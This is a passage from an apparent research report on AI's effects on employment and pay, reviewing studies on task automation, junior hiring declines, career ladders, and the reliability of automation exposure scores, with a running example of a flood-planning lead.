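Suppose AI takes over budgeting, which fills a fifth of the flood-planning lead's time. Through the second effect, a lead who is 65 per cent more productive at budgeting than at the other tasks loses about 10 per cent of their pay, while one who is 39 per cent less productive at budgeting gains about 10 per cent because they no longer do their weakest task. The effect doesn't change the pay of a lead who is equally productive at every task.

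So under the formula, being well-rounded lowers a worker's risk but doesn't raise their average gain. If AI takes over one of the five tasks and each is equally likely, the uneven leads' gains and losses also average out to zero in log terms, but they run a risk that the well-rounded lead avoids. An uneven lead who loses can partly recover by moving to a job that still rewards their strength. The protection comes from being equally good at different tasks, so a tax lawyer who is equally good at research, drafting and client meetings has it too.

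Freund and Mann then assumed that language models automate the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed, which are mostly information processing. They project that, within office and administrative jobs, workers who are best at processing information would leave and lose pay, while those who are best at customer contact and coordination would stay and earn more. The workers who would gain most are those who enter these jobs from elsewhere, having previously avoided them because they were bad at the paperwork. They also assume that workers never learn new skills.

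The projections changed somewhat when Freund and Mann (2026) allowed the prices of each occupation's output to adjust. In the newer version, moderate exposure to AI raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it. The largest gains and losses now both occur among people who stay in highly exposed jobs. Those who lose are "trapped" because AI has reduced what they could earn in the other jobs they might take. Returns to social skills and skilled manual work rise, and returns to analytical skills fall.

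For the flood-planning lead, talking to residents should therefore gain value relative to running the river model, but it doesn't follow that being able to do both is worth more than before.

### Making a task easier for everyone

AI can automate a task or make everyone faster at it. It can also lower the skill that the task requires, an effect that Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*.

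Suppose drafting a planning application requires 8 units of legal skill, and a worker with fewer is proportionally less productive. A hydrologist with 4 units is then half as productive as a lawyer with 8. If an AI tool makes both of them 50 per cent faster, that ratio doesn't change. But if it instead lowers the requirement to 5 units, the hydrologist becomes 80 per cent as productive as the lawyer, because the lawyer's skill beyond 5 units no longer helps.

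They estimated their model from the same long-running survey. In the model, workers can build up five kinds of skill by doing demanding tasks. They used language models to rate how far AI could automate, speed up or simplify each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent, and the ratio of high to low wages (90th to 10th percentile) falls by 24 per cent. Simplifying tasks causes most of that fall. It also gives people less reason to acquire skills, so average skill levels fall.

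Lower-skilled workers have been slower to adopt AI, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, their estimate of the average wage gain drops from 28 to 0.3 per cent. The gap between high and low earners still shrinks by 15 per cent, so the equalising effect is more robust than the rise in average pay.

The returns to skills fall overall. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Among university subjects, engineering, mechanics and architecture gain value, while law, political science and philosophy lose it. Someone who trained in both engineering and law would be hedged, as in Freund and Mann's formula, but would do worse than someone who put all their effort into engineering.

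Freund and Mann project a lower return to analytical skills, whereas Althoff and Reichardt expect mathematics to hold up fairly well. Their models group skills differently, so the results may not contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to choose a degree based on either model. Manual skill does comparatively well in both. Because both studies rely on the same survey and on language models' descriptions of tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

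### Exposure that falls on a few tasks

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied what happened when firms adopted AI between 2010 and 2023. They used employees' online CVs to find who built AI applications at each firm and what those applications did, then matched the applications to the tasks of the firm's other occupations. The resulting exposure score reflects the AI a firm actually used, but it misses AI bought from outside.

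Hampole and colleagues found that when a task's exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation, the firm's later job advertisements mentioned the related skills 2 per cent less. They compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, so a general slump in the occupation can't explain the fall. This is more convincing evidence of which skills lose value than a comparison of whole occupations, but it is relative, so firms may have mentioned the unexposed skills more often than before or just cut them less.

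Employment in the occupation depended on how the exposure was distributed across tasks. For example, one AI tool could do all of the flood-planning lead's legal work and nothing else, while another might do a fifth of every task. Average exposure is 20 per cent either way. The legal tool frees a whole day for the lead to spend on the other four tasks. With the second tool, the lead still has to do most of the work in every task, and there is no unaffected task to move to.

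Hampole and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure to AI reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. An equal increase in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 per cent. If the two effects simply add up, concentration would offset about half of the loss when both increase together. To check that AI caused these changes, the researchers used the fact that some firms had traditionally hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made it cheaper for those firms to adopt AI.

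This is the best observed evidence in favour of jobs that span disciplines, although the study never mentions such jobs. An AI application built for one field exposes most of a specialist's tasks but only a few of a generalist's, so a hydrology tool can threaten a hydrologist's job while making the lead's work easier.

The advantage could be smaller with today's AI, because a general-purpose model can help with hydrology, budgeting and law. That would spread exposure across the lead's whole job, much like the second tool in the example. The data end in 2023 and largely leave out generative AI. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to keep operating with it, but the balance between them could easily change.

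### Skills that gain value and workers who lose

Even when a skill complements a new technology, the people who currently do the job may not benefit. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, tracked individual Americans' earnings in social security records from 1978 to 2016. They compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They classed technology related to routine tasks as labour-saving and technology related to nonroutine tasks as labour-augmenting.

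Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of exposed workers of every age and education level. Over half of the average loss was associated with people changing employers and taking a large pay cut. Labour-augmenting technology raised an occupation's total wage bill, mainly because employment grew. New entrants earned more, but workers already in the job earned slightly less, especially if they were older, in white-collar work or better paid than their peers.

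Average pay hides this. Suppose ten incumbents earn £50,000 each and five recent entrants earn £40,000 each. If a new technology cuts the incumbents' pay to £48,000 and raises the entrants' to £44,000, the average stays at £46,667. As with the travel agents, the accounting clerks' average could have risen partly because the lowest-paid left.

Kogan and colleagues think experienced workers lose because some of their skills are tied to older technology. The flood-planning lead, a well-paid professional with fifteen years of experience, resembles the workers who lost most. Years of learning one river model are worth little once the council replaces it, and a new recruit may be quicker with the AI that replaces it. Breadth could reduce the loss, because new hydrology software doesn't make the lead's knowledge of the town's budget obsolete. The study doesn't test this, because its records don't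 show how many fields each worker knew.

### How to measure the return to breadth

In most of these studies, the skill that gains value is either expertise or social skill, both of which are different from breadth. The economist David Deming reported in 2017 that the wage return to social skills had risen, and Freund and Mann's model passes their test of whether it can reproduce this rise. But social skills, like authority or physical work, would protect a hydrologist who talked to residents as much as they protect the lead.

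A return to breadth would have to appear as extra pay for the combination of skills, over and above what each one earns. In a simple form:

log pay = a + b × hydrology + c × law + d × (hydrology × law)

If d is positive, legal knowledge raises a good hydrologist's pay by a larger percentage than a weak one's. If d also grows as employers adopt AI, AI complements the combination of the two skills. Freund and Mann's model can't detect this because it adds up skills without the last term, so legal skill raises a worker's pay by the same percentage however much hydrology they know.

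Their estimates give some indication of how rare one combination is. In their model, the correlation between analytical and social skill is 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that the two always go together. Other research puts it between 0.1 and 0.7. If both skills follow a bell curve, 27 per cent of people are above average in both when the correlation is 0.1, and 37 per cent when it is 0.7. In either case, many people have a moderate amount of both, so anyone who earns a premium for the combination probably has much more than that.

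Researchers could estimate d from people with degrees in two subjects, or from advertisements that ask for skills from several fields. But students who complete two degrees may be more able or more determined than others, and would have earned more even with one degree. Advertisements for senior jobs tend to list more skills, so the higher pay in jobs that list more skills may be a reward for seniority. Researchers would therefore have to compare people of similar ability, or jobs of similar rank, before and after AI arrived.

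Gans points out that studies which hold an occupation's set of tasks fixed will miss part of what happens to workers when firms redraw jobs. Such studies may understate how much pay depends on what each worker is best at if firms split jobs into specialist roles, and can overstate it if firms combine tasks into broader ones. Higher pay for broad skills might therefore appear first in new kinds of jobs that the official list of occupations doesn't yet include.

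None of the studies in this section isolates integrative judgement. Freund and Mann's coordination tasks come close, but someone coordinating an office's diary rarely has to weigh evidence from different fields. Klein Teeselink recommends training people in judgement, creativity and interpersonal skills, according to King's College London, but his study with Carey ranked tasks by how much expertise they need. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) scores occupations on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, and compares the scores with wages. A good carpenter has a lot of tacit knowledge but may never have to reconcile two disciplines.

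The exposure scores behind much of this research are also least reliable for jobs like the flood-planning lead's. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer AI models applied the original 2023 scoring rules, and their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores varied most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and were stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work. The lead both walks the riverbank and weighs legal advice, so the job could look either safe or highly exposed depending on which model scored it.

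## What has happened to employment in jobs exposed to AI

Pay records, unlike exposure scores, can show whether employers have needed fewer people since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payrolls, found that overall employment grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Nothing had happened by then on the scale that Dario Amodei has described. According to Chicago Booth Review, he has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

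Totals like these can hide losses among particular workers. They also don't show whether employers are using AI but still need as many people, or have hardly started using it.

### What Danish employers did with chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could tell these two possibilities apart because they knew who used AI. They surveyed Danes in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers, teachers and office clerks. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces reported how they and their employers used chatbots. The researchers then linked the answers to government records of respondents' monthly pay, hours and occupation, from years before ChatGPT's release until December 2024.

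Chatbots were already common. About 43 per cent of employers encouraged their use and 6 per cent prohibited it. Even where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had used one at work. Where employers encouraged them, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had used one, and 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Workers who used chatbots and whose employers encouraged it earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but this gap existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's pay changed after November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. If users earned 9 per cent more both before and after that date, chatbots have added nothing to their pay.

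Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study's estimates rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2 per cent in either direction. The study found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by the same amount as hours elsewhere, to within 2 per cent, and the people who already worked there before chatbots arrived didn't lose hours. The estimates for single occupations are much less precise, so they could have missed a moderate gain or loss among journalists, for example.

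The work itself did change. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks because of them, roughly twice the share in other workplaces. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that people used AI properly. AI also created extra work for one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly because their students used it.

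In Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise wages, but Danish workers who took on new AI-related tasks have not earned more as a result. One reason may be that some of these tasks, such as working out whether a student wrote their own essay, deal with problems that AI has caused and produce nothing an employer would pay more for.

### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The American data come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout, and ranked their occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' middle exposure score, β. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths.

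So for every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations at the end and 110 in the others. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15 per cent.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data, so their losses hardly affect the total.

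Employers mostly reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

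A small cut in hiring can noticeably reduce the number of young workers, even if nobody is dismissed. Suppose a region's councils employ 100 planning assistants under 26. Each year 30 per cent of them quit, are promoted or turn 26, and the councils hire 30 replacements. If the councils start hiring only 26 a year, the number of young assistants falls to 96 after one year and about 90 after four. The people who lose out are applicants who would otherwise have been hired, and they don't appear on the councils' payrolls.

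### White-collar jobs that never appeared

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, covers office workers of all ages. It estimates that the United States is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, explain that this is the difference between the current total of about 31.9 million and the 33.4 million there would be if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

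More than half of the 1.5 million shortfall is therefore expected growth that didn't happen, and the size of that part depends on how the earlier trend is extended. If the trend overstates normal white-collar employment by just 1 per cent, the shortfall is about 1.2 million. The other 700,000 is an actual fall in employment, but its size depends on the starting date. April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom, so some of those jobs might have disappeared anyway.

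The report also finds that the shortfall in workers comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021–2026, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. The 2021–2026 average includes the weak final year, so the fall from earlier years was probably somewhat larger.

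### How the findings fit together

Like the American study, Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found that early-career employment had declined in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard also had data, which the American study lacked, on which firms had adopted chatbots. Those firms didn't cut the share of young workers any more than other firms did.

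The Danish estimates also limit how much of the decline adoption can explain. The early-career share of employment in the Danish occupations was about 8 per cent and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the estimates allow for an extra fall of at most 0.33 points. These workplaces make up 43 per cent of the total, so adoption can explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of the decline.

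But comparing adopters with non-adopters misses anything that affects both. Suppose every employer of junior analysts, whether or not it uses AI yet, cuts their number from 100 to 90 because it expects AI to do the work soon. Employers of junior nurses increase theirs from 100 to 110. The Danish method compares 90 with 90 and finds no effect, while the American method compares 90 with 110 and finds a shortfall of 18 per cent.

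In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, says that employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon and so see no reason to train new graduates. If he is right, jobs are disappearing before anyone has automated their tasks, and hiring could recover if employers turn out to be wrong about AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard accept that anticipation of this kind would push their estimates towards zero. They think other effects on non-adopters are small, partly because 99.5 per cent of survey respondents who didn't use chatbots said AI hadn't affected their earnings. But everyone in the survey had a job, so it couldn't include applicants nobody had hired.

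The Danish records also end eighteen months earlier than the American ones, in December 2024, and concern chatbots rather than AI agents that can carry out longer pieces of work. The American gap widened by four points in the last eleven months of data. A Danish study with records up to 2026 might well find larger effects.

Employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4 per cent in the American payroll data, while white-collar employment fell nationally. This is partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample includes only firms that stayed in the data from 2021 to 2026. Firms that survive tend to grow, so employment rises faster in this sample than in national statistics. The sample also overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations, and the gap among young workers is smaller in national surveys. The 19 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate for the whole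 country.

### Other reasons for slow hiring

Irwin and Brown report that researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates, remote work and education affected the gap among young workers. The table compares employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms in the data since 2018. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

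| Adjustment | Gap in growth, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Earlier over-hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same pattern when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, where the hiring boom was especially strong. They also note that employment in exposed occupations, relative to others, was back to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later decline took it below that level. But employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, which makes comparisons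 with the past less reliable.

Education matters most, because adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves a range that includes zero. This would fit Levanon's second explanation for the shortage of entry-level jobs, that the number of young graduates is growing faster than the number of jobs that require a degree. But AI may be why graduate jobs are scarce, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

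Computer science graduates are a popular but poor test case for AI's effects on employment. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that some of them face a job market as tough as in a major recession. AI is unusually good at writing code, but technology firms also hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and either would make it harder for these graduates to find work.

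Data on how people use AI provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations in which people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude from those in which they tend to work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing over whole tasks was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among people aged 22 to 25, and the association weakened steadily with age. Among workers over 40, growth was slightly higher in occupations where people worked with Claude more. Neither interest rates nor a surplus of graduates would obviously produce this pattern.

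AI has therefore probably contributed to the slowdown in junior hiring in the United States, through automation, employers' expectations of AI, or both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the size of AI's contribution is very uncertain.

### Whether broad roles have fared differently

None of these results compares generalists with specialists. The 11 Danish occupations include neither managers nor consultants. The American study groups occupations by exposure, so it could put a project lead who combines four fields in the same group as a clerk.

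Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reports that the entry-level share of jobs fell from 41 to 26 per cent in consulting, from 43 to 28 per cent in software and from 35 to 22 per cent in data work. Each share fell by a little over a third, so consulting's variety of tasks doesn't seem to have protected its junior jobs. This is slight evidence against Imas and Shukla's example of consultants as people protected by having many tasks.

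But it doesn't refute them. A junior consultant may spend most of the week on slides and spreadsheets, which is a much narrower job than that of the partner who advises the client. The entry-level share can also fall if firms hire as many juniors as before but increase their hiring of experienced people. Counts of junior and senior consultants, rather than their shares, would show which happened.

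Experienced workers have done better than young ones, and most people who lead interdisciplinary projects are experienced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Both findings are encouraging for the flood-planning lead, but equally encouraging for a hydrologist with fifteen years of practice.

Age, like authority to decide, could make broad occupations look safe even if breadth has no effect. Suppose that in every exposed occupation, employment of people under 26 falls by 11 per cent and employment of everyone else rises by 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of project leads are under 26, their number grows by about 9 per cent. If 30 per cent of research analysts are under 26, their number grows by less than 4 per cent. A newspaper could report that generalists are thriving, even though employment within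 each age group changed by the same percentage in both occupations.

A fairer test would compare people of the same age in occupations with the same exposure score, to see whether those in broader occupations more often kept their jobs or found new ones. Researchers could do this with the payroll data if they also rated how many disciplines each occupation draws on. The closest evidence so far is Hampole and colleagues' finding that occupations lost less employment when their AI exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, but their data mostly predate generative AI.

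### Junior jobs as training

Even if experienced generalists keep their jobs, they will eventually need successors, and Garicano worried that AI would take over the junior work that trains people. An assistant who sorts residents' comments, runs the river model and drafts planning applications gradually learns when the model is wrong and which objections will end up in court.

A council may have little reason to keep training assistants once AI can do much of their work. Suppose training an assistant for five years costs £100,000 more than using AI, and produces a lead worth £150,000 more to whichever council employs them. The region gains £50,000 from the training. But if half the assistants leave for another council once trained, the council that pays can expect only £75,000 back, so it uses AI. The assistant could accept lower pay in return for the training, but few people can afford to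 give up £100,000 at the start of their careers.

Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, build a model in which workers learn by doing tasks and can later become managers. When workers can learn a lot from their work, the economy can settle into either a high-learning or a low-learning stable state. Cheaper automation makes people better off in the high-learning state and worse off in the low-learning state. The same AI tool could therefore help one profession train its successors and leave another without any, depending on how much juniors still learn.

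In Gaur's November 2026 model, automating one occupation can also increase automation further up the career ladder. Higher pay is one way this could happen. Suppose a lead costs £70,000 a year and an AI system that could replace the lead would cost £90,000. The councils keep their leads. But if they have hired few assistants for ten years, qualified candidates are scarce, and a lead's pay may rise to £100,000, making the system cheaper than the lead even though it has not improved.

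The shortage of experienced generalists protects them at first because they are hard to replace, but it can later give employers a reason to replace them. High pay for leads might also persuade councils to train assistants again, but training takes years, and a council that needs a flood plan by next spring can buy the system immediately.

Earlier automation slowed people's careers, including those of university graduates. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on American workers between 2000 and 2016, when industrial automation was spreading. Rising wages added about $16,100 to expected lifetime earnings, but workers became less likely to move into better-paid jobs, which cancelled almost $12,500 of the gain. Pinar Yildirim, one of the researchers, attributes much of this to a "missing middle rung" of the career ladder.

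UCLA Anderson Review's *Think Your Job Is Safe From Robots?*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that the losses reached workers in industries that had automated little or nothing. A job can lose value because automation has removed the better job it used to lead to. The research doesn't cover generative AI, but a planning assistant whose own tasks are safe could be affected in the same way if AI took over the planning lead's tasks.

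AI may also open other routes into broad work. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since November 2022, and the earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers access to expertise they would otherwise lack. If so, a hydrologist could use a chatbot to move into budgeting or planning and become a generalist without first working as a planning assistant.

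This is promising but far from certain, because people who have just changed occupation may have more questions to ask a chatbot, and a job change often brings a pay rise anyway. The link was strongest in IT support and office work, and absent in occupations such as teaching and accounting that require years of formal education. A flood-planning lead's four fields probably resemble accounting more than office support in this respect. A chatbot can explain a by-law to a newcomer, but it is less clear that it can replace years of seeing which schemes failed and why.

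The payroll data can't settle this yet. If a lead needs fifteen years of experience, someone who failed to get a junior planning job in 2023 would have been ready to lead in about 2038. Until then, councils can keep appointing people who trained before AI arrived, and employment figures for experienced generalists may look healthy even if hardly anyone is learning to replace them.

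## How far task data can predict the future of occupations

Payroll records cover only the past, so anyone asking whether councils will still employ flood-planning leads in 2038 needs a forecast. Most forecasts of automation start from lists of tasks. The best-known forecast appeared in 2013, long enough ago to compare it with what has happened since.

### How 47 per cent became 9 per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put 47 per cent of American employment in occupations at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to predict the label from nine O\*NET ratings of things machines were bad at, such as finger dexterity, originality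 and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and those above 70 per cent counted as high-risk. Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate.

In tests on labelled occupations it hadn't seen, the model ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels follow a pattern, but not that they are right. Some of the model's predictions also contradicted the labels. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable and accountants as automatable, but the model gave both a 94 per cent probability of being automatable.

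Frey and Osborne also made an early version of the claim about generalists, concluding that the safest occupations were generalist ones that require an understanding of people and specialist ones that produce new ideas. Their example of a generalist was a chief executive, who negotiates contracts and confers with board members. But none of their nine ratings measures how many fields a worker draws on. Chief executives looked safe largely because their work takes social skill, which would have lowered a hydrologist's estimated risk by the same amount if the job required as much of it.

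Three years later, in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated that 9 per cent of workers in the United States had a probability of automation above 70 per cent. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but combined them with an international survey that asks adults what they do at work. They estimated how the probability varies with a worker's own tasks and gave each worker a separate probability. Across 21 countries, the share of workers above 70 per cent also averaged 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

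The result changed so much because people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave all bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation. But only 24 per cent of these clerks do neither group work nor face-to-face work, both of which Arntz and colleagues regard as hard to automate. In an office of ten clerks, all ten would be high-risk under the first method, but only two or three under the second if working with other people brings a clerk below the 70 per cent line.

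Part of the fall probably comes from the statistical method. Suppose half of all workers have a probability of 90 per cent and the other half 20 per cent, so half are above the line. If the survey answers didn't help to distinguish the two groups, the best prediction for everyone would be the average, 55 per cent, and nobody would be above the line. The real answers did help, so the effect would have been weaker, but it would still have reduced the number of workers predicted to have very high probabilities.

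The share of jobs counted as high-risk also depends on where the threshold is set. A later OECD paper, according to a summary carried by the Center for Jobs, put 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries above a 70 per cent risk of automation and another 32 per cent between 50 and 70 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the high-risk share would have been 46 per cent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure.

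The 9 per cent estimate is also not an independent check on the 47 per cent, because both depend on the same 70 labels. If the researchers in 2013 misjudged what computers would be able to do, both figures are wrong.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about, and accountants were among them. Their estimated probability of automation was 94 per cent for accountants and 98 per cent for bookkeeping clerks. Yet the official projections that Silicon Continent cites show the number of accountants growing and the number of bookkeeping clerks falling, a difference that the nearly identical scores did not predict.

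A less precise forecast did better here. According to Kiersz's *Which jobs can't be done by robots?*, David Autor told a conference of economists in 2014 that he expected jobs to resist automation for the next few decades if their routine tasks were "too intertwined" with tasks that need interpersonal and other human skills. An accountant's work fits that description better than a clerk's. But Autor gave no list of occupations and no probabilities, so his forecast is much harder to prove wrong.

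The clerks' decline isn't much of a success for the 2013 forecast either. Autor and Thompson's figures show that their number had been falling since 1980, so a forecaster who extended that trend would also have been right. The same goes for bank tellers, which the forecast also rated at 98 per cent. Their number had already peaked in 2008.

The tellers also show a weakness in the 9 per cent estimate. Almost every teller talks to customers, which lowers a worker's risk in Arntz and colleagues' method. Cash machines didn't replace these conversations, but online banking made many of them unnecessary because customers stopped coming to the branch. Shop assistants may be in a similar position. Only 4 per cent of them work without group work or face-to-face contact, but people who buy online don't need an assistant.

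Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89 per cent chance of automation, but ride-sharing apps changed the job first. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* reports that the apps made it easier to become a driver, which tripled the number of drivers and cut their wages by about 20 per cent. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, so the forecast may still come true, but a driver who had prepared for robots in 2013 would first have faced lower pay and many more human competitors.

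Employment can also hold up for a long time and then fall. During the Industrial Revolution, new machines made British textile workers far more productive, and the industry remained one of the country's biggest employers, with over a million workers. According to 80,000 Hours, its employment began to decline a generation later, after power looms had automated more of the work and foreign competition had grown. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until about 2033, so it is too early to make a final judgment about their forecast for occupations such as accounting.

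Few occupations have disappeared over longer periods. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, James Bessen (2016) traced the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010. He found that only one, lift operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Another 37 disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a newer technology made the occupation obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Like the tellers, telegraph operators lost their work because customers found another way to get what they wanted.

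Meanwhile, many new kinds of work appeared. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. A forecast based on the tasks of 1940 would have left out most of the work people do today.

Both findings are compatible with heavy job losses. The United States had half a million fewer bookkeeping clerks in 2018 than in 1980, but the occupation is still on the official list. Similarly, councils could cut nine out of ten flood-planning leads, and the title would remain in every database that lists it.

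### What exposure scores leave out

Today's exposure scores estimate where AI could save time, a more modest aim than Frey and Osborne's, which was to estimate which occupations machines could take over. The scores still depend on O\*NET's lists of tasks, which don't record how the tasks fit together. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, writing in a passage that Lund and colleagues quote that if the lists misrepresent how people do most of their work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

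Integrative judgement is especially easy to miss because it happens between the listed tasks. O\*NET does mention it for some occupations, such as chief executives, whose tasks include conferring with staff and others to "coordinate activities, or resolve problems". But the description doesn't specify which activities or problems, and a person or an AI model rating the task still has to decide whether AI could halve the time it takes.

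The score also depends on how many tasks O\*NET lists for such work. With the five invented tasks from the start of this report, the flood-planning lead's middle score was 70 per cent. For the same working week, the score would be 88 per cent if O\*NET left out the fifth task, the recommendation, and 50 per cent if it split that task into three: meeting residents, weighing the evidence and recommending a scheme.

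Another problem is how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. For the lead, this choice only moved the score between 60 and 80 per cent. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) calculated how it changes the results for the whole American workforce. They counted the workers in occupations scoring above 50 per cent, first with the 2023 ratings and then with new ratings from seven open AI models that could consult news reports and research summaries.

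| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Exposed workers, 2023 ratings | Exposed workers, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Even if people agree about what AI can do, the number of exposed workers under the 2023 ratings can therefore be 5.5 million or 74.1 million, depending on how much credit is given for software that nobody has built yet. With no credit, the new ratings give two and a half times as many exposed workers as the old ones, and with full credit they give a third fewer. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because it depends on the purpose of the score. A government planning next year's retraining courses might give little credit for unbuilt software, whereas a student choosing a career should probably give more.

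How researchers prompt the models matters almost as much. With half credit, the count was 69.0 million when the seven models rated tasks from the description alone. It fell to 39.0 million when they also received the documents and details of working conditions and had to break each task into steps. All seven models are much smaller than the leading ones, so they may underestimate what the best AI can do.

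Scores for a single occupation can change greatly. In this table, the 2026 scores come from a version that gives more weight to models whose ratings match records of how people use Claude. Frey and Osborne's figures instead measure the probability that computers could do the whole job. Yet newspapers and career guides use all three kinds of number to answer the same question.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Exposure score, 2023 | Exposure score, 2026 |
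|---|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 50% | 96% | 21% |
| Market research analysts | 61% | 50% | 89% |
| Paralegals | 94% | 53% | 86% |

In order of publication, these studies gave court reporters moderate cause for concern, then serious cause, then less, though the work itself may not have changed.

Lund and colleagues describe a study by Morgan Frank and others, which found that different exposure scores agree only weakly, and that some even point in opposite directions. No single score predicted the risk of unemployment well. A combination of five did better, but still explained only about 30 per cent of the differences in that risk between occupations. That is enough to help decide which occupations to watch.

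### Measuring what people do with AI

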